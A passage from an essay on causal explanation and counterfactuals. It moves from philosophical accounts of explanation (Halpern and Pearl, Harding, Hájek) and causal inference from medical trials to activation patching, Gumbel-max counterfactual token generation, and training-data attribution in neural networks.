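Harding and colleagues object that Halpern and Pearl expect listeners to know too much in advance. Bob would already have to be sure that if Alice was in Rome, being there caused her tan, but he could learn this from her answer. On their own account, "because I was in Rome" means that being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan. If Bob believes Alice, he can rule out every situation in which it was not. He becomes certain that Rome was sunny, and his probability that she also went to a salon falls from 22% to 10%. If he knows that it rained, her claim is false in every situation he considers possible, so he can't learn from it in this way and will still wonder why she is tanned.

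They also reject the requirement that an explanation cite something the listener didn't know. In another of their examples, a house burns down. Bob knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not which of these can cause a fire. "Because the roof was thatched" can be the best answer, even though he already knew about the roof, because he learns from it that the thatch mattered. Halpern and Pearl's general definition doesn't allow this answer, since it too requires that Bob be unsure whether the roof was thatched.

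They also don't think an explanation should always be as short as possible. Suppose two roommates both drank Bob's milk and he wants to ask the culprits to stop. Naming both is more helpful than naming one, but the definition rules out naming both because either name is enough by itself.

With these conditions gone, all that remains is that the outcome occurred and that the explanation cites an actual cause of it. Harding and colleagues think that the other features of good explanations come from the way people talk to each other, and they model this in three steps:

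1. A literal listener takes an answer at face value. He rules out the situations in which it is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.
2. A speaker who knows the actual situation works out what this listener would do after each possible answer. She tends to choose the answer that leads to the best result for him, after subtracting the cost of saying and understanding it.
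3. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose that answer and not another.

An explanation's goodness is then the result the sophisticated listener can expect in the actual situation after hearing it, minus the result he could have expected without it.

In the fire example, Bob lives nearby in a house with a thatched roof, and the same things that caused the fire could threaten his house. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, either is enough, or a fire needs both. Suppose a new roof costs £4,000. If thatch can help cause fires, keeping the old roof will cost him £5,000 in damage on average; otherwise it will cost him nothing. Before he hears an explanation, he expects damage of ¾ × £5,000 = £3,750, which is less than the price of a new roof, so he keeps the old one.

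Suppose that the fire needed both thatch and drought, so Alice can truthfully cite either. If she cites the thatch, Bob learns that his roof is dangerous and replaces it. He pays £4,000 instead of losing £5,000, so the explanation has a goodness of £1,000. If she cites the drought, a literal listener would put the expected damage at ⅔ × £5,000, or about £3,333, and keep his roof. A sophisticated listener would conclude that thatch played no part, since a helpful speaker would otherwise have mentioned it, and would also keep his roof. Both do what they would have done without the explanation, so its goodness is zero.

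Often a speaker doesn't know what the listener needs to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a default task based on Woodward's idea that explanations show people how to change outcomes. The listener picks one variable to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would alter the outcome. Under Bob's original beliefs, changing whether Alice goes to Rome would change whether she gets a tan if Rome is sunny and she avoids the salon, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The salon scores 0.6 and the weather 0.45. Rome is therefore the most useful thing for Bob to know about if he wants a tan himself.

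### Correct explanations that mislead

An explanation can be correct without being useful to the listener. If a new roof cost only £3,500, Bob would replace his thatch without asking anyone. Hearing that the drought caused the fire would persuade him to keep it. He would save £3,500 but could expect to lose £5,000, so the explanation has a goodness of −£1,500, even though the drought was a cause of the fire. In Harding and colleagues' account, a "because" sentence is true if it cites an actual cause, and the listener's beliefs and aims determine only whether it is worth saying.

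A listener can affect which answer is correct only by affecting what the question means. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, or why he ate the apple rather than some other food. His hunger may help answer the first question, but not the second if there was plenty of other food. Once the meaning is clear, the correct answer depends on what caused what.

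Strevens compared studying how scientists communicate to an astronomer's study of atmospheric distortion, which is worth doing because it gives a clearer view of the stars. Harding and colleagues reply that much of what philosophers have said about explanation itself is really about how people communicate explanations. They have a good case when it comes to the preference for explanations that are short and that tell the listener something new, since both follow from wanting to be helpful with little effort. But they build the requirement that an explanation cite a cause into the meaning of "because" at the start, rather than deriving it from the aims of conversation.

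Their account also changes what we should expect a listener to know. Woodward objected to Hempel that people cannot understand an event through facts they don't grasp. Bob did not know that the fire depended on the thatch, but he can grasp this once Alice has told him. Listeners therefore don't need access to a counterfactual beforehand, because they can gain it from the explanation itself.

By contrast, Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the actual causal model and all the relevant background facts, and so knows every counterfactual that follows from them. The man at the desk knew far less about his inkwell, and the woman with the headache knew far less about her aspirin. Speakers like them could still choose the answer that seems most helpful given what they believe. But if they are wrong about the cause, their explanation will be incorrect, however well they understand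 the listener.

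## How can anyone know what would have happened?

Speakers who don't know the true causal model still have some evidence about what would have happened. They have seen some of what did happen, and may have read about experiments on similar cases. Judea Pearl's causal ladder helps show how much they can infer from that evidence.

The ladder sorts causal questions onto three rungs. The lowest rung concerns association, such as how often people who take a drug recover. The middle rung concerns interventions, such as how many people would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. The top rung concerns how cases that have already turned out one way might have gone differently, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. "Will aspirin cure my headache?" belongs on the middle rung, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" belongs on the top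 one.

Answers on different rungs can support opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

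If everyone took the drug, only 25% of patients would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Yet the drug looks excellent in the hospital's records, where 74% of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Counterfactuals about the untreated patients show that the doctors had nevertheless chosen well. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

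### Working out a counterfactual

Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors, as far as possible, from what actually happened.
2. Replace the equation for the variable in question with its new value.
3. Recompute the outcome, using the background factors from step 1.

Suppose a patient with this disease took the drug and survived. The first step is to infer that he is resistant, since the drug kills everyone who isn't. Nothing else about his case indicates how he would have fared untreated. The second step sets his treatment to "no drug". The third step uses the survival rate of resistant patients without the drug, which is 70%, so there is a 30% chance that he would have died without it. Skipping the first step would give 60%, the share of all patients who die without the drug.

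The calculation is easy because the example includes the equations. Doctors seldom have these for a real disease. They do have trials, and they might hope that a large enough trial could replace the equations.

### A perfect experiment that leaves the question open

Let *X* be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if she does not, and let *Y* be 1 if she recovers and 0 if she stays ill. Let *U* be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, which stands for everything else about her that matters. Here are two models of how the drug works:

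- Model A: *Y* = *U*, whether or not she takes the drug.
- Model B: *Y* = *U* if *X* = 0, and *Y* = 1 − *U* if *X* = 1.

| Value of *U* | Model A, no drug | Model A, drug | Model B, no drug | Model B, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |

Each column contains one recovery and one failure, and the two values of *U* are equally likely. So under either model, half the patients recover if researchers give them the drug and half recover if researchers withhold it. A trial with a million patients would measure these rates very precisely but give no reason to prefer one model to the other.

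Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered. If model A is true, her *U* was 1 and the drug did nothing for her, because she would have recovered without it. If model B is true, her *U* was 0 and the drug cured her, because she would have stayed ill without it. Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. Who is to blame could depend on whether that patient would have survived without the treatment.

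They also prove that such cases are typical. For almost any structural causal model with finitely many possible values and no causal loops, there is another that gives the same results for every experiment but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost any" means that a model picked at random, from any smooth distribution, has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure of size, on which the exceptions form a "meager" set. One exception is a model in which *Y* always equals *X*, where experiments do settle what would have happened.

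The theorem implies that experiments usually leave some counterfactual undetermined. They may still settle the one we care about, or at least narrow the possible answers. Bareinboim and colleagues take the theorem to show that causal inference needs assumptions as well as data, and they warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible.

### Narrowing the answer

Models A and B differ in how individual patients respond to the drug. In model A, some patients would recover with or without it, and the rest would not recover either way. In model B, some would recover only with the drug, and the rest only without it. A trial measures how many patients recover with the drug and how many without it, but nobody can observe the same patient under both conditions at once.

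For someone who took the drug and recovered, we want to know the probability that she would not have recovered without it. This is the probability of necessity, or PN. Suppose researchers decide at random who gets the drug, a fraction *p*₁ of those who get it recover, and a fraction *p*₀ of the others recover. Then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

except that PN can't be below 0 or above 1. The lower bound holds because at most a fraction *p*₀ of patients would have recovered anyway, so the remaining recoveries required the drug. The upper bound holds because only a fraction 1 − *p*₀ would have stayed ill without it. In the trial that can't separate models A and B, both fractions are one half, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

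Other trials give tighter bounds. In the case based on Woodward's patient, 68% recovered with the drug and 20% would have recovered without it. The probability of necessity (PN) is then at least 0.48 / 0.68, or about 71%.

The most common way to get an exact figure is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the drug never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened. PN then equals the lower bound. Monotonicity rules out model B, in which the drug keeps half the patients ill. The assumption is reasonable for smoking and lung cancer, since few people can have avoided lung cancer by smoking, but it is riskier for drugs with serious side effects. A trial refutes it if fewer patients recover with a drug than without it, because the drug must then have prevented some recoveries. No trial of this kind can confirm it, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge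 of how the drug acts on the body.

The probability that something was necessary for an outcome can be lower than the probability that it caused the outcome. In the invented numbers for Woodward's case, the drug and natural recovery work independently, so for about 18% of treated patients who recover, either alone would have been enough. The drug may well have cured some of these patients even though they would have recovered without it, as in other cases of preemption.

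Combining a trial with ordinary records can also narrow the answer. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example of an imaginary drug, a trial alone would leave PN anywhere from 0% to 100%. Of every 1,000 patients in the hospital's records, 215 took the drug and survived, 75 took it and died, 227 went without it and survived, and 483 went without it and died. Suppose a trial on similar patients shows that 400 in 1,000 would survive if nobody took the drug. The 227 untreated survivors are among these 400, so the other 173 must be among those who took it. At most 75 of those 173 died, so between 98 and 173 of the 215 treated survivors would have lived without the drug. The drug was therefore necessary for between 42 and 117 of them, which puts PN between 20% and 54%. The true figure, calculated from the example's equations, is 30%.

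Observing the background factors would be better still. If a blood test revealed *U*, researchers could run the trial separately for each value and find out which model was right. A patient who fell ill again could skip the drug and see what happened, but this would help only if her *U* had stayed the same. Researchers can rerun a neural network on exactly the same input, but the woman who took aspirin in 1950 could not have the same headache again. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, accept that in practice nobody can estimate effects for a single case, because nobody observes its background factors, so they use averages over cases that share the same observed features.

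The lower bound on PN also suggests why people know so many everyday counterfactuals without running any trials, since it is close to 1 whenever the outcome would be very rare without the cause. Suppose a hard knock spills an inkwell half the time, while an undisturbed inkwell spills in any given minute once in a million times. Then the probability that the knock was necessary for the spill is at least 0.999998, even without assuming monotonicity. The man at the desk needs to know that inkwells stay put when nobody disturbs them, and to have reason to think that nothing else was about to tip this one, but he doesn't need to know any mechanics.

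### Are most counterfactuals false?

In all these examples, the background factors have definite values, even if nobody knows them, so there is a definite answer to what would have happened to each patient. Some philosophers doubt that this is true of the real world.

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Alan Hájek considers a coin that nobody ever tosses. He argues that if coin tosses are truly a matter of chance, nothing makes it true that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, so the claim that it would have is false. The same holds even if the coin is so biased that tails has a one-in-a-million chance. Quantum mechanics seems to give a tiny chance to many strange events, including one billiard ball passing straight through another. Hájek concludes that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false.

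Hájek gives a good argument that a high chance of an outcome isn't enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999 were tossed 100 million times. If a chance that high were enough, the first toss would land heads, and so would every other toss, so all of them would. But the chance that all of them land heads is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same standard they would not all land heads. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises with a more biased coin and more tosses.

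Determinism would not help either. Hájek describes a fragile glass with one tough spot on its base. "If someone had struck the glass, it would have broken" does not specify where the blow would have landed, and the glass would have survived a blow on that spot. Most everyday counterfactuals are vague in this way, including the one about the man who keeps his knee still.

Hájek thinks it is reasonable to keep asserting counterfactuals, because they are usually close to something true, such as "if I were to jump, I would very probably come down". He is more critical of philosophers who define causation or explanation in terms of counterfactuals. If explanations require true counterfactuals and most counterfactuals are false, then either there are few explanations or the definition is wrong, and he suspects the definition is wrong.

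Nina Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, agrees that most counterfactuals are not true, even though people are warranted in asserting them. For example, she can say that coffee would have spilled if she had dropped a full mug this morning, because the chance that it would not have is minute. She argues that this defence requires chances for things like mugs and ice cubes even if the fundamental laws are deterministic. On her view, there is a low chance that an ice cube will form in a glass of water at room temperature, because very few of the possible arrangements of the water's molecules would lead to one. In *The Metaphysical Consequences of Counterfactual Skepticism* (2015), she argues that the natural ways of defending counterfactuals as true also depend on a particular view of chance.

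### Replies to the sceptics

Some philosophers hold that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context, so that "I would come down" is true in ordinary conversation and becomes false only when someone mentions quantum mechanics. Hájek answers that the chance of not coming down exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it. He adds that people who learn of this chance feel pressure to withdraw what they said. Someone who said at a party that all the beer was in the fridge feels no such pressure when the conversation turns to all the beer in the world.

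Keith DeRose's account makes counterfactuals unknowable instead of false. It is odd to say that a coin would land heads if tossed but might land tails. DeRose thinks both parts could be true. He thinks the sentence sounds odd because someone who asserts the first part presents herself as knowing it, while the second part implies that she doesn't. Hájek objects that some "might not" claim is nearly always true, so on this account people could hardly ever know or properly assert an ordinary counterfactual.

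Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends ordinary counterfactuals by proposing basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else in the world determines. One such fact could be how an untossed coin would have landed. Hájek rejects these facts in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if they exist, nobody can observe them, so Stefánsson has to supply separate criteria for when people know them. Sandgren and Steele (2020), in *Levelling counterfactual scepticism*, start instead from the idea that each science has its own objects and regularities. This suggests that a claim about crockery could be true because of the regularities that govern crockery, whatever physics allows individual particles to do.

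Boylan's *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* is the reply that bears most directly on knowledge. He argues that anyone who accepts Hájek's reasoning must also give up most knowledge of the future. Suppose you see a plate slip from someone's grasp but can't tell which hand it fell from.

1. You know that the plate will smash.
2. So you know that either it did not fall from the left hand or it will smash.
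3. For all you know, it fell from the left hand. So you know that if it fell from the left hand, it will smash.
4. But there is a tiny chance that it fell from the left hand and will not smash. If a tiny chance makes "would" claims false, it should make this "if" claim false too.
5. Nobody can know something false, so you did not know that the plate would smash.

Boylan thinks it is more reasonable to keep the first step and reject the idea that any chance of an exception makes a conditional false. Hájek could insist that you know only that the plate will very probably smash. That is hard to accept, but it would put counterfactuals in the same position as predictions, which people rely on all the time.

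The outcome of this dispute seems to matter little for explanation. The man at the desk can say that the ink would almost certainly have stayed in the bottle if he had kept his knee still. Hájek allows that claims of this kind can be true, and the man has good grounds for this one, which also identifies what the spill depended on. An interventionist could therefore accept Hájek's arguments and state the account in terms of how interventions would change the probability of an outcome.

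### Strong and weak access in medicine and history

Strong access requires an explainer to know what would have happened. Most claims that a treatment cured a particular patient fail this requirement, including the one about aspirin. The requirement can still be met when people almost never survive a condition untreated, as when a child with type 1 diabetes is given insulin. The smoker's doctor is a borderline case. If smoking makes lung cancer ten times as likely in people like his patient, the probability that the patient would not have developed the cancer without smoking is at least 90%, and it is unclear whether that is enough for knowledge.

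Strong access would also exclude some causes that people know. Tim Maudlin imagines a world of particles with known laws, where forces act only over tiny distances. A stationary particle starts to move just after another hits it, and nothing else has come near. We can be certain that the collision caused the motion. But if equipment was tracking the incoming particle, we may not know what would have happened had that particle missed, since the equipment might have been set to move the stationary one anyway. The witness who saw the assassin fire was in a similar position.

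Historians cannot run trials, so requiring strong access would limit them mostly to counterfactuals about the short term. If Gavrilo Princip had not fired in Sarajevo in 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand would almost certainly not have died at that moment. It is less certain that he would have survived the day, because Princip had accomplices in the city, one of whom had already thrown a bomb at the archduke's car. Nobody knows whether Europe would have stayed at peace that year. Requiring strong access would therefore exclude the claim that the assassination explains the war, if that claim requires knowing that there would otherwise have been no war.

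Weak access requires only that the explainer could find out what would have happened, so it allows many medical explanations that a stricter requirement would exclude. Doctors can combine trials with records, and someone with frequent migraines can alternate between a drug and a dummy pill for several months. Weak access still excludes explanations of many recoveries from illnesses that people have only once. Whether the patient who might fit either model A or model B has weak access depends on whether there is a test for *U*, so a new blood test could make her explanation available years after she recovered.

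In history, weak access depends on which records have survived. If a government had set an invasion date before an assassination, papers in its archive could show that war would probably have happened without the assassination. Even a historian who has not yet read those papers has weak access to that counterfactual. But no archive could establish how a peace conference that never met would have ended, and if Hájek is right about chance, there may be no fact about how it would have ended.

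## Which counterfactuals can be computed for a neural network?

A researcher who has a neural network's weights can run the same event again with one thing changed, which no doctor or historian can do. No unknown background factor affects the network's activations or the probabilities it computes from them, so the first of Pearl's three steps takes no guesswork. The researcher replaces an activation, recomputes everything that depends on it and reads off the new probabilities.

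Replacing an activation fits Woodward's definition of an intervention better than shifting the moon would, because the replacement affects the output only through that activation and doesn't change any of the output's other causes along with it.

Reruns are not always exact. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may change the order from one run to the next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers ran a large model 1,000 times on the same input, always taking the most probable word, and got 80 different outputs. Fixed hardware and specially written software remove much of this variation, so it is a practical problem that doesn't prevent the counterfactuals from being computed.

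### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer (a stage of the calculation) and one word position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If "Paris" becomes more probable, that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

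A toy network makes the arithmetic visible. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and an output, *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
*y* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂

There are only four permitted inputs:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

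To find out why the input (1, 0) gives 2, we can patch in activations from the input (1, 1):

1. Run the network on (1, 1) and save *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 1.
2. Run it on (1, 0). Now *h*₁ = 1, *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = 2.
3. Run it on (1, 0) again, but replace *h*₁ with the saved 0. Then *y* = 2 × 0 + 0 = 0.
4. Run it on (1, 0) once more, leave *h*₁ at 1 and replace *h*₂ with the saved 1. Then *y* = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

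Step 3 supports the simple explanation that the output was 2 because *h*₁ was 1. The patch leaves both activations at 0, a state the network also reaches without a patch when the input is (0, 0). Step 4 is stranger because no permitted input gives an output of 3 or makes both activations 1. *h*₁ can be 1 only when the second input is off, and *h*₂ can be 1 only when it is on.

### A state that no input produces

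The 3 is still a correct answer to a counterfactual question. It shows that raising *h*₂ by 1 adds 1 to the output, even when *h*₁ is 1. This helps to explain why switching on the second input lowers the output from 2 to 1, because the switch subtracts 2 through *h*₁ and adds 1 through *h*₂. But the 3 doesn't describe what the network does with any input, and it would be wrong to infer that switching on the second input raises the output to 3.

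Even this limited use relies on the last equation being a plain sum. Suppose the network had a third activation, *h*₃ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1), and its output were *y* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 10*h*₃. *h*₃ is 0 for all four permitted inputs, so the outputs are the same as before. Repeating step 4 now gives 2 + 1 + 10 = 13. The 10 comes from *h*₃, which never contributes to the output for a permitted input, so the result can't explain any of those outputs.

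Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a part a hidden pathway. In their small example, a network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. They take the average difference between the activations for the two classes and add it to the activations for an input from class B. The network then assigns the input to class A. For one of the two class B inputs, though, the whole effect runs through a unit that no natural member of either class activates, so the switch does not prove that the difference captures how the network recognises class A.

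They also show that patching is likely to create unnatural states. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin. One run may lie at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*). Combining the first activation from the first run with the second activation from the second run gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens with nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the activation axes. Grant and colleagues measured three common techniques on real networks, and all three produced activations that differed from the natural ones.

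An unnatural state does not always invalidate an explanation. The difference may not affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on what the researcher claims. For example, Step 4 is good evidence about how the last equation uses *h*₂ but poor evidence about how the network handles its inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative signs that some ways of altering a prompt make models behave abnormally. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist under which researchers confirm that their altered prompts resemble normal ones, and keep the model version, prompts and random seeds so that others can repeat the patch.

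Philosophical restrictions on interventions are little help here. Woodward allows even physically impossible manipulations, so he has no reason to exclude step 4. Iranzo Ribera's requirement of physical possibility probably wouldn't exclude it either, since a researcher can carry out the step in a fraction of a second, even though no input would produce the resulting state.

### Backups and comparisons

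The result of activation patching can depend on the direction of the patch. Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests what the normal answer needs, while copying them the other way tests what is enough to restore that answer (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A lamp that needs both its switch and its fuse shows how the results can differ. If the lamp is lit, turning off the switch or removing the fuse will darken it, so a test of either part identifies a cause. If the switch is off and the fuse has blown, fixing only one of them changes nothing, and a careless investigator might conclude that neither matters.

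Backups cause the opposite problem, making a disabled component look less important than it was. Some language models contain components that take over when researchers disable others that do the same job, much as the second assassin would have fired if the first had not. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The witness to the assassination could not rerun the event without the second assassin firing, but a researcher can hold a network's backup components at their original activations and then measure what the disabled component contributed.

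The choice of prompts also determines what a patch can explain. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate the parts that process the landmark. Activations from the same sentence in Italian would locate the parts that process the language. Neither patch would locate a part that does the same thing for both prompts being compared, such as one that represents that the answer should be a place. The Louvre patch therefore explains why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris", and another comparison may need another explanation.

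### The same draw again

All of this concerns probabilities. The random draw that picks each word is a background factor that nobody can work out from the weights. But computers produce their random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting state. Anyone who saved that state and knows how the sampler turns numbers into words can reproduce the numbers and work out exactly what the text would have been.

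Suppose only two words are possible. Word A had probability 0.6 and word B had 0.4, and the sampler drew A. With a different prompt, A would have had probability 0.4 and B 0.6. Whether the word would still have been A depends on the sampler.

One sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in alphabetical order, and picks the word at a random point *u*. Since A appeared, *u* was below 0.6. With the different prompt, A would have covered only the points below 0.4, so the word would have stayed A with probability 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. Another sampler puts the most probable word first. With the different prompt, B would have covered everything below 0.6, so the word would certainly have been B. Both samplers produce A 60% of the time with the original prompt and 40% of the time with the other one, so an experiment that only counts words could not tell them apart, just as a trial could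 not separate the two models of how a drug works.

The Gumbel-max method gives each word its own noise. For every word *w*, the sampler draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, computes

*g*(*w*) = −ln(−ln *u*),

and picks the word with the highest value of ln *p*(*w*) + *g*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the word's probability. Noise of this shape, called Gumbel noise, makes each word appear with exactly its own probability. To get a counterfactual, one keeps the noise, puts in the new probabilities and picks again.

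In the example, only the difference *d* = *g*(A) − *g*(B) matters, and it exceeds a number *t* with probability 1 / (1 + e^*t*).

- A appeared, so *d* was greater than ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41. The chance of this is 0.6.
- A would appear again if *d* is also greater than ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The chance of this is 0.4.
- Given that A appeared, the word therefore stays A with probability 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

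A fresh draw with the different prompt would give A with probability only 0.4, because it doesn't take into account the evidence that the original noise favoured A. If someone saved that noise, the counterfactual word can be determined exactly. It would still have been A if *d* was 1, and B if *d* was 0.2.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at every word. In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the saved ones, it repeated the next two sentences almost exactly, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The name therefore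 affected the ending, which comparing two independently generated stories could not have shown.

They also had a model generate 114 fictional people for a census, then changed each person's sex while reusing the same random noise. Most of the men had the same or a lower income when changed to women, and most of the women had the same or a higher income when changed to men. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this effect.

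If nobody saved the noise, the text still contains evidence about it. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) generate random noise that would have led the model to write the observed words, then reuse it in an altered model. Repeating this gives a range of texts that the altered model might have written, with probabilities like the 2/3 in the example.

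### Assumed noise and known noise

When the noise is inferred, the answer depends on assuming that the sampler used the Gumbel-max method. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gave a reason to favour this method, a property called counterfactual stability. If word A appeared under the original prompt, word B can replace it under another prompt only if B's probability has risen relative to A's. The sampler that puts the most probable word first lacks this property. Suppose A and B are the only possible words, and B appeared when its probability was 0.4. Under another prompt that raised B's probability to 0.55, that sampler would always have switched to A, even though B had become more likely.

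The appeal of stability isn't evidence about how any particular process works. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) proposes instead to choose whichever noise model gives the least variable estimates. This is a sensible statistical aim, but an estimate can vary little and still be wrong about what would have happened. In medicine there may be no better option, since nobody can inspect the process that determines whether a patient recovers.

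A language model's operators can do better, because the sampler is software they can read. Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern systems for running language models use the Gumbel-max method. For those systems, 2/3 is a fact about the sampler. They also found that two separate systems given the same seed and preceding text picked the same next word more than 98% of the time. Rounding accounts for the rest. If 1% of words differed, independently, a 100-word passage would come out unchanged only about 37% of the time.

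Later work applies the method where part of the noise lies outside the model. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study a language model that configures a mobile phone network at an operator's request and reports the results. The model's noise is recorded, but the noise in the phone network, such as fading signals, is not, so they infer it with a simulator. They tested this on an emulated network, where they could rerun events to learn the true answer. Their method predicted data speeds with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for making the new request and running everything afresh.

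The assumption about noise matters more when a person wrote the text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's essay, then reuse it to produce a better essay that stays close to the original. Teachers may find this useful, but the student did not write by adding Gumbel noise to probabilities, so the result shows what the model could have written in the student's place, not what the student would have written.

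Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that reusing noise word by word can fail to answer the intended question. In a text adventure, a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the animal. The reused noise favours "2" again, so a character that was cautious with the bear recklessly faces the lion. They propose holding the caution fixed instead of the symbol, which requires only samples of the model's answers, not access to its weights.

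That method probably gives the better answer if the model stands in for a cautious person. But if the question is what this software would have done with this draw, the sampler would have carried over a bias toward the symbol "2", however silly the result.

### Other training data

Training a model again without a certain web page in its data is the direct way to find out whether it would still answer "Paris" if that page had been missing. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), doing this for one example after another typically takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the result instead.

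Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same data differ. Most earlier methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead ask what a particular model would have done. This question has a definite answer because they hold the starting weights and the order of examples fixed.

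They give each training example a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would remove it. They then calculate how fast the model's error on a test question changes as each weight changes. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are these rates for the examples to be removed, the predicted change in the error is

−(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …).

This method extrapolates linearly from the actual training run, so it works best for small changes. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training pictures from an image classifier, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They did equally well on a language model with two billion weights, but only for data used in a final round of training. Their predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data.

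The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects, and many standard procedures must be altered to meet this condition. Applying the method to a single test question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of questions together and estimating the separate answers. The largest model tested in the paper has 92 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

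Even with more computing power, the question of how a training example influenced a network would be ambiguous. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that one has to specify which behaviour to measure, what to do to the example, and how training responds. They compared different choices on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, small enough for them to calculate the answers almost exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking after a single step of further training had almost nothing in common with the ranking after training had fully readjusted.

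A web page could be missing from the training data in several ways, just as Suzy could do nothing in many ways in Hall's example. Training takes examples in batches, so one could leave a gap in the page's batch, or move every later example up by one place, which would change all the later batches. Each choice gives a definite counterfactual, but "if the page had been missing" could mean any of them.

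### A missing concept

It is harder still to say what a model would have done if it had lacked a concept, such as gender. Many researchers think that networks represent some concepts as directions among their activations. If *h* is a list of activations and *v* is the concept's direction, with length 1, one can remove the concept by computing

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

Removing the component along direction (1, 0) from activations (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Another method replaces the 3 with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. The two methods can give different outputs, but both show what happens when a trained network loses something it learned to use.

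A network that never acquired the concept might have found another way to do the same job. The toy network makes this vivid. If it "lacked *h*₁" because someone set *h*₁ to 0, the input (1, 0) would give 0 instead of 2. But a network with just one activation could compute

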